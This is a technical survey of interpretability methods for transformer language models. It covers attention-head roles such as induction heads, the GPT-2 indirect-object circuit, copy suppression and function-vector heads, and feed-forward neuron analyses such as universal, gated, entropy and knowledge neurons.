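Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, distinguish three claims about a head and a relation, such as the one between a pronoun and the noun it refers to. The first is that the head attends to the relation on average. The second is that this attention is necessary, meaning that forcing it down to 1% damages the translation. The third is that it is beneficial, meaning that forcing it up to 99% improves the translation. In the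 language models they studied, a head's average attention to a relation didn't necessarily match its influence on performance. They suspect that several heads can do the same work.

### Induction heads

Suppose a text contains "violet engine" and later "violet" again. An induction head raises the probability that "engine" comes next, but only in combination with a head in an earlier layer.

At "engine", a previous-token head attends one position back and writes a vector that identifies "violet" into the residual stream. In a later block, the induction head's key matrix uses that vector to compute the key at "engine". When the model reaches the second "violet", the induction head's query matches this key, so the head attends to "engine" and its OV matrix copies "engine" to the output. This is called K-composition because the earlier head's output changes the later head's keys. The need for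 an earlier head explains why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in attention-only models with two layers but not in those with one.

The rule works for any two tokens, so it can be tested on random ones. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) give the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. Grammar and common phrases don't help predict random tokens, so the model can only use the repetition. They call a head an induction head if, on the second copy, it attends to the token that followed the current token in the first copy (prefix matching) and its output raises that token's logit (copying).

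Wang and colleagues ran such a test on GPT-2 small, using sequences of 100 random tokens repeated once. They also used these sequences to look for heads with two other roles. Heads are labeled block.head, with both numbers counted from zero, so 5.5 is the sixth head of the sixth block.

| Role | Attention measured from position $i$ to | Heads that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | $i-1$ | 2.2 and 4.11 (the top two) |
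| Duplicate token | $i-100$ | 0.1 and 3.0 (in the top three) |
| Induction | $i-99$ | 5.5 and 6.9 (in the top five) |

A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.007 on the induction test. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 ranked among the 20 heads that wrote most strongly towards the correct next token, so they also passed the copying test.

Some heads find the earlier occurrence of the current token just as an induction head would, but then lower the logit of the token that followed it instead of raising it. Prefix matching alone would label them induction heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) nevertheless argues that prefix matching is enough to identify induction heads, because copying ability is spread across nearly all heads and so doesn't distinguish them.

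Random tokens also favour token-level induction heads, which matter for copying nonsense. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind, concept-level induction heads, which attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy the whole word's meaning. These matter for tasks such as translating a word. With the token-level heads ablated, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word.

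### The indirect-object circuit

The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small divide into seven classes. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they work as follows:

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write its position |
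| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and write the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer name movers away from the subject |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
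| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute more when the name movers are missing |

Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 are "fuzzy" members of their classes. Head 5.8, for instance, puts less than 0.1 of its attention on "went", though only the first token gets more.

The evidence is most direct for the name movers. Across 500 examples, the attention one of these heads paid to a name had a correlation above 0.81 with how far its output pointed along that name's unembedding vector. Wang and colleagues also passed names through each head's OV matrix, simulating a head that attended only to the name. That name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This supports the claim that these heads copy names in general, but it doesn't show that they copy only names.

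For the inhibition heads, the question is how they make the name movers choose "Mary". Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' input to the name movers' queries with its value from prompts with three unrelated names, and the name movers then attended more to the first "John". The inhibition heads could be passing on which name to avoid or which position to avoid. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that changed the name, the position or both, and measured the logit difference:

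| Name information | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From random names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position lowers the logit difference by 4.54, and reversing the name lowers it by 1.78. The inhibition heads therefore mostly transmit a pointer to where the repeated name first appeared. Adding text before the sentence leaves the difference at 3.57, so the pointer seems to encode the distance between the two mentions rather than an absolute position.

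The pointer comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing these heads' outputs with ones that carried the wrong position caused at least 88% of the drop from patching the inhibition heads directly, while changing the name but keeping its position caused less than 8%. The circuit therefore uses the position of the induction heads' match, not the "went" that these heads would normally promote. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads encode this position.

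The case for treating the backup heads as a class is the weakest, because they are grouped by how they respond to an ablation rather than by a function they share in normal use. Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, looked for heads that then wrote strongly to the output, and kept eight that had no other label and an effect above 2%. Before the removal, four of the eight behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one attended to the second "John" and wrote against it.

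To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three names. The 26 heads in the circuit, with the feed-forward sublayers left in place, preserved 87% of the logit difference. But a 13-head version with no negative, backup or fuzzy heads came even closer to the full model, so this test can't be used to determine which heads belong. A harder test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compares the resulting logit differences. In a search for the worst case, the researchers found sets of heads whose removal made the two results differ by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the full model's original logit difference. The circuit evidently leaves out heads that can take over when others are missing.

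A model can solve the task without heads in these roles. Adhikari trained a one-layer model with two heads and no feed-forward sublayer on a symbolic version of the task with six names and two sentence patterns. The model reached perfect accuracy. One head's output mainly represents the sum of the two names, and the other's mainly represents the correct name minus the wrong one, so adding them roughly cancels the wrong name. The model has no separate heads for inhibition or moving names, so a researcher can't infer a head's role from an algorithm that would solve the task.

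### Copy suppression across all text

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 make the right answer less likely on the Mary and John prompts. Wang and colleagues speculated that the heads stop the model from being too confident. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages that resembles GPT-2's training data, and found that the head has a more general role.

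For example, given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". On the Mary and John prompts, the name movers predict "Mary", which has also appeared earlier, so head 10.7 suppresses it by the same rule, even though it is the right answer.

The weights support both halves of this account. For 84.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary, the token is among the ten that the OV matrix suppresses most when the head attends to it. To test the QK matrix, McDougall and colleagues used a token's unembedding vector as the query, which imitates a stream that already predicts the token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best-matching key was the one for the same token. On real text, in 78% of cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten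 it suppressed most.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour the account covers, they kept only the part of its output that fits. They kept what the head read from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting, and within that only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from. They replaced everything else with averages. If $\bar D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average distance between the model's normal predictions and its predictions after this edit, and $\bar D_{\text{mean}}$ is the distance after replacing the head's entire direct write with its average, then

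$$\text{effect explained}=1-\frac{\bar D_{\text{kept}}}{\bar D_{\text{mean}}}=76.9\%.$$

They measured distance by KL divergence, a standard comparison of two probability distributions. The 76.9% result is strong evidence for a main role, since the test covers ordinary text instead of one sentence pattern. However, the edit keeps the head's own attention weights on the surviving tokens, so the result doesn't show that the account can predict how strongly the head will attend. McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain exactly when, or how much, the head suppresses. The figure also covers only the head's direct effect, which accounts for most of its influence on prediction error.

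Copy suppression also explains some self-repair. When the researchers removed the name movers, later heads compensated, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of that compensation. The prediction of "Mary" was weaker without the name movers, so the negative heads subtracted less from it. The backup heads compensated by attending more to names that the name movers were no longer copying.

A narrow set of prompts can produce a label that is accurate but too specific, as with head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. On the Mary and John prompts it's a negative name mover, and on repeated random tokens it's an anti-induction head. It has the highest score of any head in the model on both tests. Neither set of prompts alone would suggest the more general rule that the head suppresses any token the model is about to repeat.

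A narrow test can also miss one of a head's roles. Head 0.10 didn't stand out as a duplicate-token head on random tokens. On web text it attends mostly to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier mention. The random sequences contained too few repeated names to show this. The 15 sentence templates in the Mary and John study all end where a name should follow, so they can't show what the same heads do in code, arithmetic or a passage without people.

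### Function-vector heads and the choice of test

Induction heads became the leading explanation for in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its later predictions. Olsson and colleagues compared 34 models during training and found that induction heads formed as this ability suddenly improved. They had causal evidence for small models but mainly correlations for large ones. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) later tested removing the top 1% and top 3% of heads by prefix-matching score. Models then did much worse on tasks defined by a few examples in the prompt, while removing random heads did far less damage.

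A rival explanation is that some heads write a vector that represents the task, such as "give the capital of this country". Adding this vector, called a function vector, to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without any examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) looked for such heads in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They took prompts with ten worked examples and shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task. They replaced a head's output on these prompts with its average output on unshuffled prompts, and measured how much this helped the model give the right answer. A head's function-vector score is the average of this effect over many tasks.

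In seven of 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score did not overlap with the top 2% by induction score. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

This correlation can make ablation results misleading, because some induction heads also carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy severely. On this reading, the effects attributed to induction in the earlier study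 came from heads with both properties.

The measure of in-context learning matters as much as the choice of heads. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's prediction error at the 500th token of a text with its error at the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The two groups of researchers were therefore partly explaining different things.

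The function-vector score already measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures attention on random tokens, so we would expect heads chosen by the function-vector score to matter more on few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for choosing and testing heads, which rules out a fit to particular tasks but doesn't remove this advantage. Their result is good evidence that induction heads aren't the main cause of few-shot performance in larger models. It is weaker evidence about what function-vector heads compute, because the function-vector score doesn't specify a mechanism.

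An attention plot alone wouldn't have distinguished function-vector heads from induction heads. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that the heads with the largest effects in GPT-J attended to the answers in the worked examples, as induction heads would, but several of them showed no induction pattern on repeated random tokens. The two roles may still be related, because Yin and Steinhardt saw many heads start as induction heads during training and later become function-vector heads, but saw none do the reverse.

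### Inferring roles from weights alone

Every test so far depends on someone choosing the right text. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, avoid this by reading a head's role from its OV matrix without running the model. Their method, MAPS, starts with the token-by-token matrix from the second step of the procedure and a list of token pairs that share a relation, such as France and Paris. The head's score for the relation is the fraction of pairs in which the second token is among the $k$ tokens that the head promotes most when given the first:

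$$\phi_R=\frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R}\mathbf 1\big[t\in\text{top-}k(s)\big].$$

For most relations, $k$ is 10, but it is 25 in Llama models because their vocabulary is larger. Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing the relation if its score is at least 15%. With 100 countries, for example, the head would have to promote the right capital for at least 15 of them.

On prompts such as "This is a document about England", the correlation between these scores and the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B's heads was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for capitals, but only 0.45 for matching a work to its location. For a word's last letter, it was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when it could attend to the whole prompt.

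Removing the heads that MAPS selected had large and often specific effects. The table shows one model's accuracy after removing these heads and, for comparison, after removing the same number of random heads. The control tasks depend on other relations.

| Relation | Nothing removed | Selected heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, before and after removing selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
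| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Name copying | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90, 0.92 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |

Heads for capitals seem quite specialised, while those for comparatives evidently have other functions too. Some of the damage may also come from replacing the heads' outputs with zeros, since Elhelo and Geva removed up to 150 heads at once in models of this size and 250 in the largest.

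MAPS can also work without a list of relations. It finds the tokens whose vectors the OV matrix lengthens most and gives the resulting pairs to GPT-4o to describe. This produced descriptions for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, including one head that maps a unit of time to the next longer one, such as a day to a month.

Because the method uses only the OV matrix, it shows what a head would write if it attended to a token but not when it would attend there. It covers relations between single tokens, so it can't identify an inhibition head that writes a position. It found relation heads mostly in the middle and upper layers. They may be concentrated there, but scores based on the output vocabulary also tend to favour late layers.

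### Heads with several jobs

Many heads are hard to describe with a single label. Elhelo and Geva found heads that implement several relations, especially in smaller models. Maka and colleagues report "general-purpose" heads that improve translation when made to attend to any of several relations. Such polysemantic heads may look specialised for whichever task a researcher studies.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, try to label the separate jobs. They apply singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts in order of strength:

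$$W_Q^{\top}W_K=\sum_i\lambda_i\,q_ik_i^{\top},\qquad W_OW_V=\sum_i\omega_i\,o_iv_i^{\top}.$$

Here $q_i$, $k_i$, $o_i$ and $v_i$ are directions in the stream, and $\lambda_i$ and $\omega_i$ are strengths. A pair of tokens gets a higher attention score if one lies along $q_i$ and the other along $k_i$. The vector the head writes has length $\sqrt{\sum_i\omega_i^2(v_i\cdot z)^2}$ before the attention weight scales it. The directions come from the matrix products, so they don't depend on the head's arbitrary internal coordinates.

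Cho and colleagues had a language model describe the text that activates the top three directions of each type in every head of Llama 3.2 1B. They scored each description by how well it predicted which other passages activate the direction. They used the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and runs from 0 to 1. Random guessing scores 0.143.

In head 25 of layer 11, one query direction responds to festivals such as Christmas (0.96), and the matching key direction responds to months, holidays and seasonal events (1.00). Two value directions have labels about Christmas (0.93) and Halloween (0.96). When "pumpkin" follows "Halloween", the head moves holiday information to "pumpkin". Setting the strength of that query-key pair to zero weakened the attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween". A researcher who had named this the "Halloween head" would have missed its other directions,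 which respond to locations.

Some labels worked less well. Among the published examples, one for file extensions and place abbreviations scored 0.67, and many directions scored zero. Even a high score can mislead, because Cho and colleagues point out that automatic labelling can produce plausible descriptions for random directions. The ablation is better evidence that the holiday directions matter, but it tests their effect on attention, not on the model's predictions. A direction may also mix several meanings or capture only part of one. Finally, the QK formula above leaves out the rotation in Llama's rotary embeddings, so its directions describe the attention scores exactly only when a token attends to itself.

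## Working out what a feed-forward neuron does

A neuron is simpler than a head in that its output is a multiple of the same vector whatever the text. To describe the neuron's function, a researcher has to find out what determines the multiplier's size and sign, and how the rest of the model uses the vector.

### A procedure for a single neuron

1. Record when the neuron fires on a large and varied sample of text. Read examples from the whole range of activations, including the negative end if the neuron is gated. Suppose a neuron's ten strongest activations all fall in book reviews, but 95% of the text that activates it at half that strength has nothing to do with reviews. The top ten would suggest a label that is wrong for most of what the neuron does.

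2. Find out what it writes. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by the output vector, $W_Uw^{\text{out}}$, shows how far one unit of activation raises or lowers each token's logit, apart from the final normalisation. In the toy block, as its direct logit score showed, neuron 1 favours "John". If the list of tokens has no theme, the neuron may be writing for later heads or neurons, or acting through the normalisation.

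3. Compare the input weights with the output vector. If they point the same way, the neuron strengthens what it detects, and if they point in opposite directions, it weakens it. If they are at right angles, it writes something new. For neuron 1 the cosine is 0.71, so it partly reinforces its own input.

4. Set the activation lower and higher, then rerun the model. Zero and the average are the usual low settings. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, also use clipping, which lowers an activation to its average only when it exceeds the average. Record the whole next-token distribution, because some neurons change how confident the model is without changing which token it favours.

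### Neurons that several models share

Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed reading each neuron as a key and a value, and found that the keys respond to recognisable patterns. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of phrases about periods of time that end in "a". Geva, Caciularu and colleagues then argued that the values build up a prediction by promoting concepts, meaning sets of related tokens.

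A pattern in one neuron could be an accident of one training run. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, therefore looked for neurons that reappear when training starts from different random weights. They took five GPT-2 models with the same design and training data, ran them on 100 million tokens, and correlated every neuron in the first model with every neuron in the other four. Some correlation would turn up by chance, so they also correlated each neuron with random mixtures of the neurons in a layer. A neuron's score is

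$$\varrho_i=\frac14\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j\rho_{ij}^{m}-\max_j\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big),$$

where $m$ runs over the four other models, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a mixture. If a neuron's best matches average 0.8 and its best mixtures average 0.2, it scores 0.6.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium, about 1.3%, scored above 0.5. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled cut-off, but the shares are low for models that differ only in their random starting point. The other neurons may still be meaningful, since two models could represent the same thing with different combinations of neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training and found that over 80% of shared neurons were still shared at later checkpoints. Ablating the shared neurons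 significantly raised the prediction error.

The shared neurons are usually easy to interpret. They are inactive most of the time and occasionally strongly active, as we would expect of a neuron that detects one thing. The most common kind is found in the first two layers and fires on a single word or word fragment. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron fires on the letter itself and less strongly on tokens that start with it. Other neurons respond to a comma just before the current token, the token's position in the text, plurals or verb forms, or places in Canada or Japan.

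Many of these neurons have near-duplicates in the same model, so ablating one in the fourth step of the procedure may have little effect if several others fire on the same word. Gurnee and colleagues found very few exact copies, though, and suggest that apparent duplicates may differ on rarer inputs or average out one another's errors.

### Promotion, suppression and switching heads off

In the later layers, almost all the shared neurons have a clear effect on the vocabulary. Some promote a coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, by raising their logits and leaving most others alone. Others suppress such a set by lowering its logits. A third kind splits the vocabulary, for instance by raising the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the rest. Promoting neurons become more common from about the middle of the network, but suppressing neurons outnumber them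 in the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in all five GPT-2 medium models and in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They therefore revised the earlier account to say that late feed-forward sublayers both promote and suppress concepts.

The first two steps of the procedure have to go together because some neurons suppress tokens. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years fires far more often when the next token is a year, so its activating texts alone would suggest that it predicts years. Gurnee and colleagues think that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that promoting and suppressing neurons together produce a better-calibrated estimate.

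A neuron can also matter because of what a later head does with its output. Many heads attend to the first token when they have nothing to do, and in GPT-2 medium the median head's output vector for that token is 19.4 times shorter than its average for other tokens. A neuron that increases this attention therefore switches the head off. To find candidates, Gurnee and colleagues score a neuron against a head by

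$$h=(W_Q\,w^{\text{out}})\cdot k_{\text{first}},$$

where $w^{\text{out}}$ is scaled to length 1 and $k_{\text{first}}$ is the head's key at the first token. Neuron 4.3594 had the highest score in its layer for head 5.0. When they removed its write from that head's input alone, the head attended less to the first token and wrote a longer vector. Listing the tokens that this neuron promotes would not have revealed any of this.

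### The two signs of a gated neuron

When a SwiGLU neuron's gate reading is positive, the neuron adds its output vector if the up reading is positive and subtracts it if the up reading is negative. A slightly negative gate reading reverses these signs and makes the activation weaker, while a strongly negative one switches the neuron almost completely off.

Gerstner and Schütze sort gated neurons into six classes by comparing each neuron's output vector with its two input vectors, gate and up. They count two vectors as aligned if their cosine is above 0.5 or below −0.5. For the gate vector, only the absolute value of the cosine matters, because flipping the signs of the up and output vectors together leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

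| Output vector compared with up vector | Aligned with gate vector | Not aligned with gate vector |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite direction | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Not aligned | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

Suppose a neuron's up and output vectors both represent "review" as the next word, and its gate detects that a verb should come next. This conditional enrichment neuron strengthens the stream's existing evidence for or against "review" when a verb is likely. A conditional depletion neuron would weaken that evidence instead.

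In Llama 3.2 3B, 25% of neurons write along at least one of the directions they read, and the share reaches 50% in some early-middle layers. Two random vectors of the model's dimension typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so chance can't explain the overlap. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. All 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze examined lean towards enrichment in the early-middle layers and towards depletion at the end. In GPT-2, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with opposed input and output weights sit mostly in early layers, so findings about older ungated models may not apply to gated ones. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the enrichment neurons add related facts about a concept, such as "Dublin" for "Ireland", but they haven't tested this by ablation.

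Most neurons have gate and up vectors nearly at right angles, but the two vectors may still detect the same concept. For example, if the gate vector is $(1,0)$, the up vector is $(0,1)$ and a concept lies along $(1,1)$, both vectors have a cosine of 0.71 with the concept. The neuron's activation is strongly positive only when the input has a positive dot product with both vectors, so the neuron checks for the concept twice and responds to a narrower range of inputs. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. In OLMo-7B, neuron 28.9766 double checks for "well". Its strongest positive activation in their sample is on an "Oh" followed by "well".

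Two other OLMo neurons show what a researcher would miss by looking only at positive activations:

- Neuron 30.10972 promotes "when" by activating negatively. This happens when the stream points away from "when" but towards other words about time. If the words about time are absent too, the neuron activates positively and suppresses "when" further. The positive examples alone would make it look like a neuron that only suppresses the word.

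- Neuron 31.9634 belongs to the depletion class and usually works against "again". But on the token "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the gate reading is slightly negative and the up reading is positive. The activation is therefore negative, and subtracting the output vector makes "again" more likely. With ReLU in place of Swish, this effect would vanish.

Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons in the last few layers that had especially clear effects on the vocabulary, and they acknowledge that others could be harder to interpret. Even among the chosen neurons, the strongest negative activations of neuron 31.9634 had no obvious connection with "again".

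### Neurons that change confidence

Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last block of GPT-2 medium, 23.945, that barely changed the logits relative to one another, even though its weights were among the largest in the model. Training penalises large weights, so they should have shrunk if the neuron did nothing useful. When the researchers fixed its activation at high values, the divisor in the final normalisation rose sharply and the model became less certain, but the rank of the correct token stayed almost the same.

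Suppose, for example, that the stream has three numbers and every token's unembedding vector has a zero in the third position. Without one neuron's output, the final vector is $(3,4,0)$, with length 5. The neuron adds $(0,0,12)$, which raises the length to 13. After normalisation, every logit is 5/13 of what it was. A logit difference of 3.9 falls to 1.5, and the odds fall from about 49 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1, but the tokens' ranking doesn't change. Direct logit attribution holds the divisor fixed, so it gives this neuron a score of zero.

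Stolfo and colleagues confirmed this mechanism for what they call entropy neurons. Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions have almost no influence on the logits, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into those. They replaced the activations of six entropy neurons and 100 random ones with their averages, once with the final divisor free to change and once with it frozen. Freezing the divisor removed a substantial part of the effect of replacing the entropy neurons' activations, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for the random neurons. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

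One of the strongest, neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 small, makes the model's error slightly larger when the model is right and much smaller when it is confidently wrong. Its activation also changes when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens twice in a row and, during the second copy, clipped the neuron's activation to its average from the first. This lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence in the repetition. Forcing induction head 5.1 to attend only to the first token lowered the neuron's activation, and doing the same to heads 5.5 and 6.9 as well brought it close to its level on the first copy.

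Token-frequency neurons also change confidence, but they do act on the logits, raising or lowering each token's logit according to how common the token is in the training data. Neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens. This moves the model's prediction closer to the overall token frequencies, evidently because the model otherwise overpredicts common tokens. A list of the tokens this neuron promotes would contain rare tokens with no shared meaning, so a researcher could easily dismiss the list as noise.

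These roles aren't completely consistent. Gurnee and colleagues found cases where raising an entropy neuron's activation made the model more certain, and Stolfo and colleagues report that the effects vary between models.

### One neuron, different datasets

The most familiar way to label a neuron is to read the ten or so texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the resulting label can depend on which dataset the texts come from. When the texts came from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described characters handling objects, as in "Lara pulled out the document".

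The units in this experiment are the 768 coordinates of BERT's final vector at the marker that opens each input, so they belong to the residual stream and aren't feed-forward neurons. The experiment still tests the method of reading top examples, which researchers also use on feed-forward neurons.

Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A clear pattern is therefore no evidence that a neuron is a special direction. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

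Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so different sentences lie furthest along a given direction. Nearby sentences tend to share a topic, so the sentences furthest along a direction often resemble each other even if the direction has no meaning. Annotators also differ in how readily they see patterns. One found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

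Reading sentences from across the whole range of activations helps in interpreting a neuron. For 23–30% of pairs of a neuron and a common word, depending on the dataset, the word became steadily more or less frequent as activation rose, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. This held in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, far more than chance would produce, so some directions have a consistent meaning. The ten sentences with the highest activation may not reveal that meaning, because they can have something else in common.

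*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that predict one particular token may be less likely to change their apparent meaning between datasets, because predicting that token gives them a fixed function. The paper draws each neuron's top examples from at least two parts of a mixed dataset. This offers some protection, but two sources are few given that neuron 221 appeared to have a different meaning in each of three datasets.

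### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) claimed in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* that a few feed-forward neurons express a given fact. They gave BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and used integrated gradients to score how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the right answer. For each prompt, they kept the neurons with at least a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons that passed this threshold for most paraphrases of the fact, to remove those that respond to wording or grammar.

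"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" identified an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared 0.09 of these neurons on average. Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Changing the most active neurons, selected by an otherwise identical procedure, had almost no effect. On new sentences from the web, the knowledge neurons' average activation was 0.485 when the sentence mentioned both parts of a fact, with the answer masked, and 0.019 when it mentioned only the first part.

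Dai and colleagues adjusted the sharing threshold until the average number of neurons was between two and five, so the small number is less of a discovery than it looks. The 29% fall is also relative, so a right answer with a probability of 0.80 would drop to 0.57 and still be the model's first choice.

Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar. For phrases such as "those horses", they found one BERT neuron for singular words like "this" and another, 9.1094, for plural words like "these". The search identified the plural neuron for every pair of a plural word and a noun that they tested. Setting it to zero made plural words less likely, including some that weren't part of the search, such as "several". But it also made "scattered" less likely, which is grammatical with singular nouns and merely more common with plural ones. They concluded that the neurons track which words tend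 to occur together and that this doesn't amount to knowledge of a rule.

The edits also rarely changed the model's choice. In the most affected set of grammar sentences, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests on other models where editing knowledge neurons succeeded 1.66% to 47.86% of the time. They also tested a related method that rewrites feed-forward weights. After they used it to change Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

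The search returns a handful of neurons even for grammatical patterns, which nobody would call facts. This doesn't by itself refute the claim about facts, since a model could use a few neurons for each. The small effects of the edits are a more serious problem for the idea that the neurons store a fact. Dai and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, writing that if a relation is spread over more neurons, controlling it means changing more of them. That would explain the weak edits, but it contradicts the claim that a few neurons are enough.

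The method is still in use. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) treats the activity of these neurons as a sign that a model is recalling a fact while it reasons, and assumes that the same neurons are involved in recalling that fact in every context. The paper does not answer Niu and colleagues, whose results give reason to test this assumption first. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that these neurons help raise the probability of certain answers to certain prompts.

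### Descriptions written by language models

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 feed-forward neurons, too many for people to examine one by one. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all of them. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, trace most later systems to this approach. A second model, called the describer, receives pieces of text that strongly activate a neuron, with each token's activation rounded to a scale from 0 to 10. It writes a short description, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s".

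Later systems kept the basic idea. In 2024, Choi et al. at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, described the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. In 2025, Gur-Arieh et al. and Kopf et al. extended the approach to several models.

| Study | Models whose neurons it describes | Describer | Source of the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 | WebText |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini | Chat logs and web pages |
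| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini | The Pile |
| Kopf and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o-mini | C4 |

In 2026 Cho and colleagues used the same idea for directions inside attention heads, as described earlier.

A describer that sees only activating text has enough information for only the first step of the procedure, and usually for only part of it. If all the examples come from the top of the activation range, it can't tell what the neuron does at ordinary strengths. If they all come from one dataset, it can be misled by the same illusion as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators. Rounding activations to 11 levels loses further detail. For a gated neuron, the examples must also include both positive and negative activations. Otherwise, the description of neuron 30.10972 would leave out the contexts in which it promotes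 "when".

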